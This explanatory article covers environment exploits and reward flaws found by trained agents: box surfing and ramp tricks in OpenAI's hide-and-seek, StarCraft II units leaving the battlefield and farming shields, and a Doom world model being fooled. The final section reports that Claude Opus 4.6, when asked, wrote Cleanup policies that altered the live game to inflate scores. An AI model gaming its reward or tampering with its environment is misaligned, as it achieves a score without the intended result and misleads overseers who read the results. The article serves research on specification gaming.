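# Environment exploits discovered by agents trained through self-play

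## Self-play, autocurricula and environment exploits defined

Self-play trains game-playing programs by having them play one another. Programs trained this way surpassed the best human players at Go and chess, and researchers have since applied the method to simulated physical worlds, where the players have bodies and can push objects. An environment exploit is an unintended way of achieving the stated objective through a flaw or omission in the simulated world. In the best-known case, from a game of hide-and-seek at the AI company OpenAI, seekers learned to get into the hiders' forts by riding on top of boxes.

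### A chase between two drones

One small game illustrates most of the vocabulary. In *Agile Interception of a Flying Target using Competitive Reinforcement Learning*, Gavin, Lacroix and Bronz (2026) set two simulated drones against each other in an empty, box-shaped arena. The pursuer carries a round net, and the evader has to stay out of it. Both are equally manoeuvrable, because a lone pursuer cannot catch a faster target.

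Each drone is an *agent*, meaning something that observes, acts and learns from the results. A hundred times a second, it receives a list of numbers (its own velocity and orientation, the other drone's relative position and velocity, and the distances to the walls and the ground) and returns another list, which sets its thrust and rates of rotation. The rule that turns the first list into the second is the agent's *policy*. Here the policy is a small neural network with two layers of 256 units, and training adjusts the numbers inside it.

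*Reward* is the score that steers the adjusting. A catch gives the pursuer 10 points and costs the evader 10. Hitting the ground or leaving the arena costs either drone 30. There is also a small running term, a thousandth of a point per metre at every step, which favours the pursuer for being close and the evader for being far away. Reinforcement learning, the general name for this kind of trial and error, searches for the policy with the highest expected total:

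$$\mathbb{E}\left[\sum_t \gamma^t r_t\right]$$

where $r_t$ is the reward at step $t$ and $\gamma$ is a discount slightly below 1. Gavin and colleagues use 0.99, so a catch one second away, a hundred steps later, counts for about 37% of a catch right now.

An *episode* is one play of the game from fresh starting positions. It lasts at most ten seconds, or 1,000 steps, and ends early on a capture, a crash or an exit from the arena.

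All of this happens inside a *physics simulator*, a program that computes where everything goes next. This one models air drag, motor speeds, transmission delays and collisions, and runs about 350,000 steps a second on a single graphics card. The whole training run took two billion steps and roughly an hour and a half, equivalent to about 230 days of flying. That speed is the reason for using a simulator, and it is also one reason flaws are found. A fault in the physics that would appear once in a month of flight will appear about seven times during the run, and if it increases an agent's reward, training will reinforce the behavior that exploits it.

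Even this simple game needed changes to its rewards. The penalty for leaving the arena is three times the reward for a catch, so the pursuer has good reason to avoid the walls, and the evader can quickly learn to fly right beside them. To discourage this, Gavin and colleagues added a narrow buffer zone along every wall that penalizes only the evader, with a penalty that grows exponentially as the evader nears the wall. They also gave neither drone a reward when the other crashed, because otherwise the best way to win a chase might have been to force the opponent into the ground.

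### Self-play and populations

Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *A Survey on Self-play Methods in Reinforcement Learning*, define self-play as an agent's interaction with copies or past versions of itself. Read strictly, this definition excludes the drones, because the pursuer and evader have separate networks. But *Beyond Games* (2023), a review of research applying a game-search method to problems other than games, found that many authors use the term in different senses, perhaps because there is no accepted definition.

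The wider sense of self-play, which also includes rivals that learn alongside each other, is more useful for studying exploits. There is some evidence that the difference matters little. In the hide-and-seek paper, *Emergent Tool Use From Multi-Agent Autocurricula*, Baker, Kanitscheider and colleagues (2019) gave all their agents one shared set of network weights, and also tried separate weights for each agent. Both versions went through the same six stages of strategy, including box-riding, but the separate networks needed more training.

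When two agents learn at the same time, each faces an opponent whose behavior keeps changing. One way to stabilize training is to have them take turns. *Learned Controllers for Agile Quadrotors in Pursuit-Evasion Games* (2025) trains one side while the opponent's policies stay frozen. Most large projects keep a stock of frozen policies, called the *population*, from which they choose opponents.

Zhang and colleagues describe each scheme by the probability of drawing each opponent. Suppose four versions of a policy exist and a fifth is in training. Vanilla self-play always picks version 4. Fictitious self-play picks each of the four with probability 1/4. Prioritized fictitious self-play favors harder opponents, for example by giving each a weight of $(1-x)^p$, where $x$ is the learner's win rate against that opponent and $p$ is positive. With $p = 2$, an opponent that the learner beats 50%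 of the time is drawn 25 times as often as one it beats 90% of the time.

Old opponents are worth keeping because a policy that meets only its latest rival tends to fit that rival and nothing else. *AgilePE* (2026), a third drone chase, pairs every saved pursuer with every saved evader from the same training run and records the fraction of time the pursuer keeps the evader in view. In both runs it charts, the best pursuer against the evader saved at the 10k mark was the one saved at that same mark. If pursuit were a single general skill that only improved, the last pursuer should have been the best against every evader.

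### Autocurricula

The term *autocurriculum* comes from Leibo, Hughes and colleagues (2019), in *Autocurricula and the Emergence of Innovation from Social Interaction*, an essay from Google's AI laboratory DeepMind. They begin with a person alone at a Go board, placing black stones to surround as much territory as possible. The best plan is to line the edge of the board, and once the player discovers this, there is nothing left to learn. Adding a second player with white stones and the same aim turns the task into Go, which has occupied people for millennia.

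Leibo and colleagues' glossary defines a curriculum as a sequence of challenges, and a challenge as a change in how well one policy does relative to others. A researcher usually has to design the sequence, but in an autocurriculum the learners generate it for one another as each adapts to the rest. This appeals to Leibo and colleagues because it might reduce the labour of building ever more training environments by hand, which they call the "problem problem".

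One of their diagrams shows the mechanism with a two-player game, which is easy to adapt to the chase. The invented figures below give the evader's chance of surviving an episode.

| What the pursuer does | Evader flies straight | Evader swerves | What it pays the evader to learn |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wobbles and cannot hold a course | 95% | 95% | Nothing |
| Flies straight at the evader | 10% | 70% | Swerving |
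| Aims ahead of the swerve | 60% | 20% | Flying straight again |

In the top row, the evader's choice makes no difference to its survival, so it can't learn to swerve by trial and error. Once the pursuer learns to hold a course, swerving raises the evader's survival rate by 60 percentage points, even though the arena, the physics and the evader's reward function are unchanged. The pursuer's progress has created an incentive to swerve that nobody wrote into the task.

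In the bottom row, the evader ends up back where it started. Leibo and colleagues acknowledge that in games built like rock-paper-scissors, an autocurriculum can cycle forever through the same challenges. Old strategies can also return if newer policies have forgotten how to counter them. They therefore advise training against as large and varied a set of older policies as possible. The same reasoning should hold for exploits. When opponents learn to counter a trick, the flaw in the simulated world remains, so the trick will work again if they forget the counter.

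The real drones followed a pattern similar to the one in the table. The pursuer's total reward rose while the evader was still predictable, fell steeply once the evader could dodge, and recovered when the pursuer found another way to catch it. Gavin and colleagues report several such cycles before both curves levelled off. They take this as a sign that the pair was nearing a Nash equilibrium, where neither side can gain by changing its strategy alone. That may be so, but the curves would also flatten if both sides had merely stopped finding anything new.

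Each new stage of an autocurriculum gives agents a reason to try parts of the simulated environment that were not worth visiting before, and some of those parts will have flaws. This alone does not establish whether competition produces more exploits than ordinary training.

### Environment exploits and reward flaws

Researchers often use "reward hacking" or "specification gaming" for any case where an agent collects reward in a way its designers did not intend. Dharna, Lu and colleagues (2026) divide these cases into two kinds in *AI Finds A Way*, a collection of 26 accounts of surprising machine behaviour.

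The first kind is a *reward flaw*, a fault in the scoring that lets an agent score highly without producing the intended result. A clear example is CoastRunners, a boat-racing video game that also awards points for hitting targets along the course. An agent trained to maximize its score found a lagoon where it could circle and knock over the same three targets each time they reappeared. It caught fire, rammed other boats, went the wrong way and did not finish the race, yet it scored on average 20% more than human players. The simulated water and boat worked correctly, but the designers had wrongly assumed that points would reflect progress in the race.

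The second kind, the environment exploit, comes from a flaw in the environment and can occur even when the scoring is sensible. Designers leave many rules unwritten because human players would follow them anyway, out of common sense or familiarity with the game, but only programmed rules constrain an agent. In the DeepMind article *Specification gaming*, Krakovna, Uesato and colleagues (2020) treat the choice of training environment as part of the task specification, just as the reward is. They see a simulator bug as a symptom of "a failure of abstraction", in which the designers assumed something false about the world they had built, often without noticing.

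Exploits can occur without an opponent. One example from Krakovna and colleagues is a simulated robot that, while training to walk, hooked its legs together and slid along the ground. An exploit also doesn't imply any intent to cheat, since training strengthens whatever behaviour scores well. In another case, described by Dharna and colleagues, the agents "did not know that this behavior was undesirable".

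Dharna and colleagues call the boundary between the two kinds "necessarily fuzzy", and an early version of hide-and-seek shows why. The play area had no edge, and the hiders had a head start. The hiders learned to pick up a wall and run backwards with it for the whole episode, keeping it between themselves and the seekers, and they won every time.

Changing either the world or the reward can stop hiders from running away forever. Walls around the play area make the escape impossible. A 10-point penalty for straying too far leaves it possible but not worthwhile, because hiders earn only 1 point when all of them are out of sight. An agent's expected total reward depends on both the physics and the scoring, so changing either can make the same policy unrewarding. OpenAI's researchers changed both. For that reason, Dharna and colleagues classify the case as an environment exploit, though they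 say it "could easily have gone" under the other heading.

Unlike a wall, a penalty works only if it outweighs what the agent gains from the exploit. A penalty can also disturb the rest of the training. In the drone chase, the extra penalty for approaching the walls slowed the evader's learning, and for a while the pursuer became very good at catching an evader that was too predictable for it to learn much from.

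Cases seem better sorted by whether the score reflected the intended result than by how engineers fixed them, because a different fix would put the same behaviour in a different category. The runaway hiders really were hidden, so their score was accurate and the fault lay in the environment, which had no boundaries. The boat scored highly without finishing the race, so the fault lay in the scoring.

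It does not settle every hard case. Dharna and colleagues also describe agents being trained to command small armies in the strategy game StarCraft II. The agents learned to run their units out of the zone in which the training software controlled them. The game's built-in program then took over and fought the battle competently, which raised the agents' rewards. The researchers changed the boundary rule, so this counts as an environment exploit by the repair test. Dharna and colleagues say it would have counted as a fault in the reward if the researchers had instead penalized the agents for leaving. Asking whether the score was true only partly helps, because the army did win its battles, but under the built-in program's control, and the reward did not distinguish those wins from the agents' own.

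## Box surfing, ramp tricks and escapes in OpenAI's hide-and-seek

The runaway hiders appeared in an early build of the game, and agents later found three more exploits. Seekers rode on boxes to get into forts (box surfing), hiders forced ramps out through the arena wall, and seekers used ramps to throw themselves into the air. The evidence for these four exploits is uneven. Baker and colleagues followed box surfing through hundreds of millions of episodes and measured some of its effects, but most of what people outside OpenAI know about the two ramp tricks comes from a few video captions.

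### The rules of the game

Each episode sets one to three hiders against one to three seekers in an arena simulated with the MuJoCo physics engine. The agents are spheres. The arena contains three to nine movable boxes (at least three of them elongated), two movable ramps, and fixed walls and rooms whose layout changes each episode.

An agent can move, grab an object and lock an object, all in the same step. It moves by applying a force to itself along the floor or a torque that turns it. Grabbing fastens the agent to the nearest object until it lets go. Locking fixes an object in place, and only the agent's team can then unlock it. An agent can grab or lock only objects that are close by and in front of it.

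Agents see other agents and objects within a 135-degree cone, unless something blocks the view. They also have 30 range sensors, spaced evenly around them, that measure distances like a lidar.

An episode lasts 240 steps. For the first 96 of these, the preparation phase, the seekers cannot move and nobody scores. In each of the remaining 144 steps the hiders get 1 point if all of them are out of sight and lose 1 point if a seeker can see any of them. The seekers get the opposite. If $H$ is the number of scored steps in which every hider is hidden, the hiders' total is

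$$R = H - (144 - H) = 2H - 144$$

A fort that holds to the end therefore earns the hiders 144 points. If a seeker gets in halfway through the scored part of the game and keeps a hider in view, their total drops to zero. The hiders lose as many points when one of them is seen as when three are, so the seekers need only one way into the fort.

This scoring includes no reward or penalty for using boxes or ramps. The only other term is a 10-point penalty for agents that go outside a square 18 metres across.

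### Six stages of strategy

The agents started by running about crudely and went through five further changes of strategy.

| Stage | Episodes into training | What the agents do |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Running and chasing | From the start | Hiders flee, seekers chase |
| 2. Fort building | About 25 million | Hiders push boxes together or against walls, lock them and stay inside |
| 3. Ramp use | About 100 million | Seekers drag a ramp to the fort, go up it and jump in |
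| 4. Ramp defence | About 110 million | Hiders take the ramps to the edge of the play area and lock them there before building |
| 5. Box surfing | About 380 million | Seekers use a locked ramp to get on top of a box, then ride the box to the fort |
| 6. Surf defence | About 458 million | Hiders lock all the boxes before building |

The first five counts follow Baker and colleagues, who give the third and fourth as intervals, with ramp use coming 75 million episodes after forts and ramp defence 10 million after that. The last count comes from Quanta Magazine's *Playing Hide-and-Seek, Machines Invent New Tools*, which puts box surfing slightly later than Baker and colleagues do, at almost 390 million. Some news reports add up the intervals incorrectly. Engadget's *OpenAI experiment proves that even bots cheat at hide-and-seek* dates ramp defence to around 85 million games, which omits the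 first 25 million.

In a passage about training settings, Baker and colleagues give a second figure for ramp defence, writing that their default model needed 132.3 million episodes, or 34 hours, to reach that stage. This is about 20% more than the 110 million episodes their intervals add up to, and they don't explain the difference. Agents pick up a strategy gradually and at different times in different runs, so the date of a stage depends on the cutoff used. All the counts in the table are best read as approximate.

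Over those 34 hours, the system ran nearly 4 million episodes an hour. At that rate, ramp defence appeared on the second day and box surfing after about four days. Bowen Baker, the lead researcher, gave a matching account in 2019, telling Thor Benson of the news site *Inverse* that the agents played nearly 500 million games within five days, with about 4,000 running in parallel.

After the hiders learned ramp defence, 270 million episodes, or nearly three days of computing, passed before a new strategy appeared. The researchers had expected ramp defence to be the last one. Had they stopped at 300 million episodes, they would have seen no new strategy for 190 million episodes and had good reason to think that the hiders had won and that no more strategies would emerge. A long period without new strategies in self-play is therefore weak evidence that a simulated world has no exploits left.

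The agents' progress also depended on a critic that could see the whole arena, including everything hidden from the agents. The critic is a second network used during training. It predicts how many points are still to come, and the learning algorithm uses that prediction to judge whether an action turned out better or worse than expected. When the researchers restricted the critic to what the agents could see and kept the amount of computation the same, training never got beyond ramp use. With a weaker set-up like this, box surfing would not have appeared, even though the flaw that allows it would still have been in the environment.

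### How firm the stages are

Reward is a poor measure of what the agents have learned, because one side's gain is the other's loss and improvements on both sides can cancel out. Baker and colleagues therefore also tracked how far boxes and ramps moved and how many ended up locked, in both the preparation phase and the main game. They plotted these figures for three independent training runs.

Most of the stages clearly change how the agents use boxes and ramps. When hiders learn to build forts, they move and lock far more boxes during preparation. When seekers learn to use ramps, ramps start moving after the preparation phase. Box surfing produces only a slight increase in how far boxes move after the seekers are released, which shows roughly when it emerged. The paper also includes snapshots of one surfing episode, which confirm that the trick occurred. It does not give the share of episodes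 in which a seeker tried to surf, or how often a surfing seeker got inside a fort.

Three runs are also a small sample, given how much the discoveries seem to depend on luck. In *AutoDIME* (2022), Kanitscheider, who had worked on the original, and Edwards returned to a simpler version of the game. This version, the quadrant environment, has one room in a corner, two boxes and one ramp. They widened the arena from 6 metres to 9, which makes agents less likely to stumble on a useful way of handling an object, and trained at least eight runs in each condition. With random starting positions, seekers learned to use the ramp in 60% of runs, and hiders learned to defend against it in only 25%.

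The same paper shows how much those odds depend on the objects' starting positions. In another condition, a second learner chose where the boxes and the ramp started. It was rewarded for situations in which the players' critic badly misjudged the score, since a large error suggests there is something left to learn. All of those runs reached ramp defence, a strategy the designers fully expected. Since even an expected strategy can be missing from three runs in four under other conditions, the absence of an unexpected trick from a handful of runs is very weak evidence that the trick is impossible.

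*SRL* (Mei, Fu and colleagues, 2023) provides a partial check on the original results. To test their own training software, the team rebuilt the experiment on it and matched the quality of OpenAI's solution up to five times faster. The check is not fully independent, because the team included Yi Wu, one of the hide-and-seek researchers.

The early stages can also appear far more quickly. In a game with one hider and one seeker, *AgentGarten* (2026) reports shelters by round 4 and ramp use by round 10. OpenAI's agents took 25 million and 100 million episodes to reach the same stages. The hider blocked an entrance with a panel. The seeker carried a ramp to an inner wall and climbed over, and when it jumped and fell short, it moved the ramp closer and tried again. Ten rounds is far too few to learn this from scratch by trial and error, so these agents must have already known something about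 what ramps are for.

None of the three behaviours highlighted there depends on a flaw in the physics. This may be because general knowledge of the world suggests putting a ramp against a wall, but not standing on a box and trying to drag it along, which doesn't work in the real world. OpenAI's agents had no such expectations to discourage them from trying it.

### Box surfing

The traced episode mainly involves one hider and one seeker. During preparation, the hider locks both ramps and shuts itself into a fort made of two boxes and an interior wall. Once released, the seeker drags a square box that the hider left unlocked next to one of the locked ramps. It climbs the ramp, jumps onto the box, rides it across the arena to the edge of the fort, and jumps in.

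The seeker needs the ramp because, as Quanta Magazine notes, the boxes are too high to climb without one. The hiders lock the ramps far from the fort, which prevents the seekers from bringing a ramp to it. But the seekers can still walk up a locked ramp, so they can move a box next to it and climb onto the box from there.

Riding the box is the part that breaks with ordinary physics. Imagine a person standing on a crate, holding its edges and trying to shuffle it forward. Whatever push the person gets comes from pressing backward on the crate, so the forces inside the pair cancel, and the crate goes nowhere unless the person can jerk it along by using friction with the floor. In OpenAI's game an agent's push does not come from pressing on anything. The move action simply applies a force to the agent, whether or not it is touching the ground. Since a grab fastens the agent to the box beneath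 it, the two accelerate together:

$$a = \frac{F - f}{m + M}$$

where $F$ is the force the agent applies to itself, $f$ is the friction between box and floor, and $m$ and $M$ are the masses of agent and box. It is as though every agent wore a small rocket. On the floor nobody would notice the difference between a rocket and a pair of legs, and the designers had no reason to care about it until an agent got on top of something it could hold.

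Dharna and colleagues call this a bug in the physics simulator, but the OpenAI blog post they quote explains it slightly differently, by the way the agents propel themselves. The environment code that OpenAI released supports the blog post's explanation, since it implements grabbing and locking as rules layered on top of the simulator, MuJoCo. MuJoCo seems to have computed the right motion for the forces it received. The problem came from combining two reasonable rules, one for moving and one for grabbing, that nobody had considered together.

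Box surfing took so long to find because a seeker facing a sealed fort loses a point at every step whatever it does, so most of the actions leading up to a ride earn nothing by themselves. If, to use made-up numbers, the trick needs four separate actions in the right order and an untrained seeker hits on each of them once in a hundred tries, the whole sequence comes up once in a hundred million. The real odds were better because seekers had already learned to carry objects and climb ramps at stage 3. Seekers probably also got a reward partway through. A seeker on top of a box can see over walls, as Quanta Magazine points out, and seeing a hider earns a reward at once, even if the seeker never gets into the fort.

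The hiders countered by locking every box before building. This is hard for a lone hider, who has 96 steps to deal with nine boxes and two ramps, fewer than nine steps per object, and must still build a fort. Baker and colleagues found that teams of two locked 25% more boxes in the preparation phase than a single hider did, and teams of three locked 36% more.

The hiders' reward kept falling even after they had learned surf defence. According to the researchers, this was because teams of one or two often ran out of time before they had locked everything. Box surfing therefore remained partly effective despite the learned counter. The quadrant environment happened to remove the problem. Ramps there cannot be locked, so the hiders pull the single ramp into the room with them and block the doors with the two boxes. This leaves the seekers with no ramp to climb and usually no box to ride, and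 the progression ends at stage 4.

The designers left box surfing in. They could presumably have stopped it by cancelling the force on an agent that is off the ground, or by preventing agents from grabbing whatever they are standing on. Either change would also have removed the last two stages, and the number of stages was the paper's main finding. The team reacted at the time with more delight than alarm. Baker told Benson that box surfing had surprised them most, and OpenAI wrote that it had not known its environment supported some of the strategies. The paper is inconsistent about whether box surfing is a bug or a clever move.

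### Running away behind a shield

The escape across the unbounded arena depended on the hiders' 96-step head start. Suppose a hider burdened with a shield travels at a fraction $q$ of a seeker's speed, and ignore the distance between them at the beginning. After $t$ steps the hider has covered $qvt$ and the seeker $v(t - 96)$, so the seeker draws level when

$$t = \frac{96}{1 - q}$$

The episode ends at step 240, so the seeker catches up in time only if $q$ is 0.6 or less. The load could slow a hider by more than a third, and the hider would still stay ahead until the end.

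The hiders needed something to block the seekers' view at any distance, because the rules set no limit on how far a seeker can see. An agent can grab only what is in front of it, so the hiders also had to face their pursuers, which is why they ran backwards.

Accounts of the episode differ on what the hiders carried and how often the trick occurred. Dharna and colleagues, who drew on the blog post and on their co-author Jeff Clune, an early reader of the hide-and-seek paper, say the hiders carried a wall and won every time. According to OpenAI's caption, as relayed by Packt Hub, they carried a box, and did so only "in rare cases". The first difference may be one of wording, because an elongated box looks much like a section of wall, and the walls in the published game don't move. Both statements about frequency could be true if hiders discovered the trick in few training runs but could not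 lose once they had, though no published figures settle this.

No one has reported that the seekers ever found a way to stop the escapes. The arena had no edge, so they had nothing to trap a fleeing hider against. The designers ended the escapes with the outer walls and the penalty.

Dharna and colleagues interpret the penalty as a backup in case agents got past the walls, but it may have been more important than that. In their appendix, Baker and colleagues list the presence of exterior walls among the things that varied randomly between episodes. If some episodes had no outer wall, only the penalty kept hiders from leaving in those episodes. To do so, it would have to apply at every step spent outside, because a single penalty of 10 would leave a hider with 134 of its 144 points, and running away would still score higher than building most forts.

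A milder version of the behaviour persisted after both changes. In some simplified training runs without walls, hiders never progressed to building forts in the usual sense and instead moved around using boxes as shields. The penalty limits how far they can go, but carrying a box for cover is still a decent way to stay hidden without walls to build against.

### Launching from a ramp

In September 2019, OpenAI posted a clip of another trick on Twitter. In the post, which The Sociable reproduces, OpenAI wrote that seekers could launch themselves into the air by running at a wall with a ramp at the right angle. Tech Monitor reports that this gave them a bird's-eye view of the hiders.

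A seeker that rises above a fort's wall can benefit even if it comes straight back down, because it gains a point instead of losing one for every step in which it sees a hider. It can also get into the fort by coming down on the other side of the wall.

The physics is less clear than for box surfing. A slope can turn some of a running agent's forward speed into upward speed, and because the agents keep propelling themselves even in the air, they might gain more height than a real runner would. Alternatively, the simulator may have miscalculated the forces when the agent, ramp and wall pressed against one another. OpenAI listed the trick among those that exploit the environment or the physics engine in an unintended way, which fits either explanation.

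There is no reported episode count, success rate, counter or repair specific to launching, and no stage is named after it. The hiders' existing defence of locking ramps should have prevented most launches, though, because a seeker has to set the ramp at a particular angle to a wall and cannot move one that the hiders have locked.

### Pushing ramps through the wall

Hiders also removed ramps from the game entirely. They pushed a ramp into a corner of the play area at just the right angle, and it went through the wall. Dharna and colleagues give the most detailed description of this exploit, which Engadget and Benson also reported in 2019.

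In its caption, OpenAI attributes this to MuJoCo's contact physics. A physics engine typically advances time in small steps, checks at each step whether any objects overlap, and applies forces to push overlapping ones apart. An object that is continually pushed into a wall can sink in further than these forces can correct, and once it is deep enough, the shortest way out may be through the far side. Corners make this more likely because two walls push the object in different directions. This is how objects usually pass through walls in simulations, and it fits the reports that the angle mattered, but OpenAI did not publish a diagnosis of this case.

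Removing a ramp helps the hiders more than locking it, because seekers can still climb a locked ramp, which is how box surfing became possible. No one can use a ramp outside the wall, and if both ramps are gone, the seekers can neither climb into a fort nor get on top of a box. The seekers have no obvious counter, and no source mentions one.

Box surfing requires a ramp that is still in the arena. In the runs that Baker and colleagues plotted, seekers began surfing after hundreds of millions of episodes, so the hiders in those runs cannot have been routinely removing both ramps. Either removing them was hard to do reliably within 96 steps, or the trick belonged mainly to other versions of the game. The paper alludes to the trick only in a general remark about agents exploiting inaccuracies in the physics.

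The published rules for the main game don't stop hiders from pushing ramps out of the play area. The 10-point penalty there applies to agents that leave, and a hider can push a ramp out while staying inside. In the quadrant environment, agents also lose points if they take an object outside. Kanitscheider and Edwards kept that rule in 2022 and give the penalty as 10 points, the same as for leaving in person. Neither paper says that the rule was a response to the vanishing ramps, but it penalizes exactly that behavior. The rule changes the reward and not the contact physics, so a hider in the quadrant environment may still be able to force a ramp through the wall, though it would lose points.

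## Environment exploits in other competitive games

In hide-and-seek, both teams were learning, but in most other competitive games where researchers have described an exploit first-hand, the opponent was a fixed program. Three of the best-documented cases come from StarCraft, a strategy game in which players build and command armies.

### Leaving the battlefield in StarCraft II

*The StarCraft Multi-Agent Challenge* (Samvelyan, Rashid et al., 2019) introduced SMAC, a test of teamwork made up of 14 small StarCraft II battles. A separate learning agent commands each unit on one side and sees only what is near that unit. StarCraft's built-in AI, which is hand-written and does not learn, commands the other side. A battle ends when one army is dead or time runs out, and running out of time counts as a defeat for the learning agents.

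In this benchmark, agents learned to run their units out of bounds so that the built-in AI took over. Jakob Foerster, one of the benchmark's designers, told Dharna and colleagues that the team saw rewards rise in early experiments and thought the agents were learning to fight. The researchers noticed the trick only when they looked at the battles.

Leaving substantially raised the agents' reward and took very little skill. These experiments rewarded only the result of the battle. In the published version, a win scores 1 and a defeat scores −1, so an army that wins with probability $p$ averages $2p - 1$ points. Agents that lose nearly every battle average close to −1. If the early version used the same scoring and the same opponent, then one program commanded both armies after the units left. Evenly matched armies should each win about half the time, which would raise the average to about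 0. The agents could gain that point by repeating a movement command, while earning it in combat would have required good timing and choice of targets from units that cannot see the whole field.

Besides changing the boundary rule to stop the handover, Samvelyan and colleagues blocked the game's built-in routines in smaller ways. An idle unit in StarCraft II normally fires back when attacked, without waiting for an order. They removed this automatic response from the learning agents' units but not from the enemy's. They also let agents attack only enemies within a fixed range, partly to keep them from using a built-in command that combines moving and attacking.

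*QMIX* (2018), which used an earlier StarCraft II set-up, explains that such limits are meant to make the agents work out for themselves how best to fight. If a unit shoots back automatically, its agent can do nothing and still collect reward for the program's shooting, which is the same problem as the handover on a smaller scale.

### Farming shields in StarCraft II

Mikayel Samvelyan described a different exploit in the same benchmark to Dharna and colleagues, again with scripted opponents. This time the agents had a *shaped reward*, which gives points for useful intermediate steps as well as for winning. They earned points for damaging enemy units' health or shields. Units of the Protoss, one of the game's three races, have shields that recharge when they are not under attack. The agents learned to spare a Protoss unit they could have killed, let its shield recharge, and shoot the shield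 away again.

A bonus for winning doesn't necessarily stop this, because the agents can farm shields first and win afterwards. Suppose that finishing the battle now is worth $W$ points, and that waiting $d$ steps lets the agents earn another $s$ points from a recharged shield before they finish. With a discount factor $\gamma$, waiting pays if

$$\gamma^d (s + W) > W$$

Samvelyan and colleagues trained their agents with $\gamma = 0.99$. If a recharge took ten steps (an invented figure), the shield would have to be worth only about 11% of $W$. After one cycle, the agents face the same choice again, and the better option stays the same until little time is left.

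Shield farming results from a reward flaw, because the battle worked as StarCraft's makers intended but the researchers rewarded damage when they wanted victories. Leaving the battlefield is an environment exploit, because the researchers were right to reward victories but the software around the battle let another program win by leaving.

Samvelyan and colleagues judge agents mainly by their win rate. Comparing reward with win rate would expose a team that farms shields until time runs out, because it earns a high reward but loses. The handover raises both numbers, so the researchers had to watch the units to find it.

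Dharna and colleagues say the designers fixed the shield flaw before the agents began leaving the battlefield, but don't explain how. The 2019 paper describes the default reward as based on hit-point damage, kills and victory, without mentioning shields. The designers may have stopped rewarding shield damage, or the description may just be imprecise. Rewarding only the result also ends shield farming, since damage then earns nothing, but the agents learned to leave the battlefield under that scoring.

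### Sumo, penalty kicks and few physics exploits

Primary accounts of tricks like box surfing are scarce in simulated sport, even though one might expect such tricks to be common when two learning agents wrestle or play football with control over every joint. The best-known paper on simulated sport contains none.

*Emergent Complexity via Multi-Agent Competition* (Bansal, Pachocki and colleagues, 2017) describes four games built in MuJoCo, the physics engine also used for hide-and-seek: a race to opposite goals, a game of blocking the other player's way, sumo wrestling and penalty kicks. The players had either four-legged or humanoid bodies. Each agent trained against randomly chosen older versions of its opponent, which was also learning. The agents learned surprising behaviors, none of which depended on faulty physics. Humanoid wrestlers learned to knock each other over with their heads.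 In the blocking game, one humanoid raised a hand to stop the other, which learned to duck. Kickers feinted left and right before shooting.

The paper does describe reward flaws. An agent that cannot stand will almost never win a wrestling match by accident, so Bansal and colleagues began training with an extra reward at every step for basics such as staying upright, then phased it out. For comparison, they trained other agents with the extra reward kept in place permanently. Those wrestlers only stood and moved towards the centre of the ring. The goalkeepers learned to stand up but not to defend, and the kickers carried the ball towards the goal instead of kicking it. A humanoid wrestler received 5 points for each step it stayed upright and 1,000 for a win, so standing for 200 steps gave it as much reward as winning.

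Some rules in these games prevent easy wins. A blocker that has fallen over at the end gets no reward, even if its opponent never reached the goal. A goalkeeper that strays too far from the goal loses immediately. Bansal and colleagues also gave successful goalkeepers extra reward for touching the ball and for finishing on their feet because this made the defending look more realistic, but they don't describe how it looked without these bonuses.

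Physics exploits are likely to be rarer here than in hide-and-seek. A hide-and-seek agent applies a force directly to itself, which let it ride a box. The wrestlers and footballers move only by working their joints, so they have to push against something. Their arenas also contain at most one loose object, the ball.

Bansal and colleagues' agents also trained for less time than the hide-and-seek agents. They compared sumo agents from up to about the 6,000th round of training, or roughly 2.5 billion steps at 409,600 steps a round. The hide-and-seek agents needed 25 million episodes of 240 steps, or 6 billion steps, before they built forts, and more than 90 billion steps before they surfed on boxes. The tasks are too different for a close comparison, but a rare physics bug had far fewer chances to appear during sumo training.

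Such exploits may also have occurred without anyone publishing them. Samvelyan and colleagues mentioned neither StarCraft II exploit in their 2019 paper. The two first-hand accounts appeared seven years later, in a collection of 26 stories, 16 of them newly documented. Researchers who fix a bug before running their final experiments have little reason to write about it.

### Doom inside a learned simulator

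In 2018, Ha and Schmidhuber trained a neural network to predict how the shooting game Doom would unfold, then trained a player entirely inside this simulated version. In the real game, monsters throw fireballs at the player. Dharna and colleagues, quoting the original paper, recount that the player found a way of moving that kept the simulated monsters from firing at all in some episodes. When a fireball did begin to form, the player could move in a way that extinguished it.

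These monsters were a network's imitation of Doom's scripted monsters, not learning opponents, and the imitation was only reliable in situations like those in its training data. Ha and Schmidhuber had also given the player access to the network's internal state, which a human player never sees. This made it easier for the player to steer the network into unfamiliar situations, where its predictions went wrong in the player's favour. A policy that relies on those errors usually fails in the real game.

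### Policies that alter the Cleanup game

Language models can write a policy as a computer program instead of learning it through millions of episodes. In *Beyond Scalar Rewards*, Gallego (2026) had models do this for Cleanup, a ten-agent grid game. Apples in an orchard are worth 1 point each, but they grow back only while a river is fairly clean. An agent loses 1 point each time it uses its cleaning beam. All the agents benefit from a clean river, but each would score higher if others did the cleaning.

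At each of the 1,000 steps in an episode, the software passed the state of the game to every policy and got back a move. The instructions listed which parts of the game a policy could read, but the software passed the live game instead of a copy, so a policy could also change the game. An automatic check blocked programs from opening files or using the network, but it could not distinguish reading the game from changing it.

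In a separate test, Gallego asked Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 to look for exploits, and it wrote five policies that altered the game. One agent ran each policy while the other nine ran fixed programs, so no opponent was learning. In one condition, the nine ran a simple hand-written program that walks to the nearest apple and never cleans, and in the other, an optimized program that does clean.

| What the policy altered | Points against simple programs | Points against optimized programs |
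|---|---|---|
| Nothing (ordinary play) | 17 | 104 |
| Its own position | 34 | 1,000 |
| Its rivals' ability to act | 103 | 103 |
| The pollution in the river | 765 | 765 |
| The supply of apples | 999 | 999 |
| A combination of these | 1,000 | 1,000 |

The maximum score is about 1,000, or one apple per step. Moving instantly to an apple gains little when the river is filthy and apples are scarce, but it earns nearly ten times as much as ordinary play when nine other players keep the orchard growing. Disabling rivals gained nothing against the optimized programs, because those programs had been cleaning the river.

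Creating apples helped the other players. Among the simple programs, the group's total rose from about 0.1 points per step to 5.99. By that measure, the nine supposed victims went from around 10 points each to about 555. The best set of ordinary policies written by language models averaged 2.75 points per step in Cleanup. Anyone who saw only the group's results would have mistaken the exploit for outstanding cooperation, much as Foerster's team took rising rewards for progress.

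Gallego's test shows that a model could find these exploits when asked to, but not that it would do so unprompted. Gallego found no evidence of this behaviour in the main experiments, which used two other models, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. The obvious fix is to give policies a read-only view of the game or to run them in a separate process. Changing the reward would not help, because an apple is worth 1 point regardless of how it appeared.

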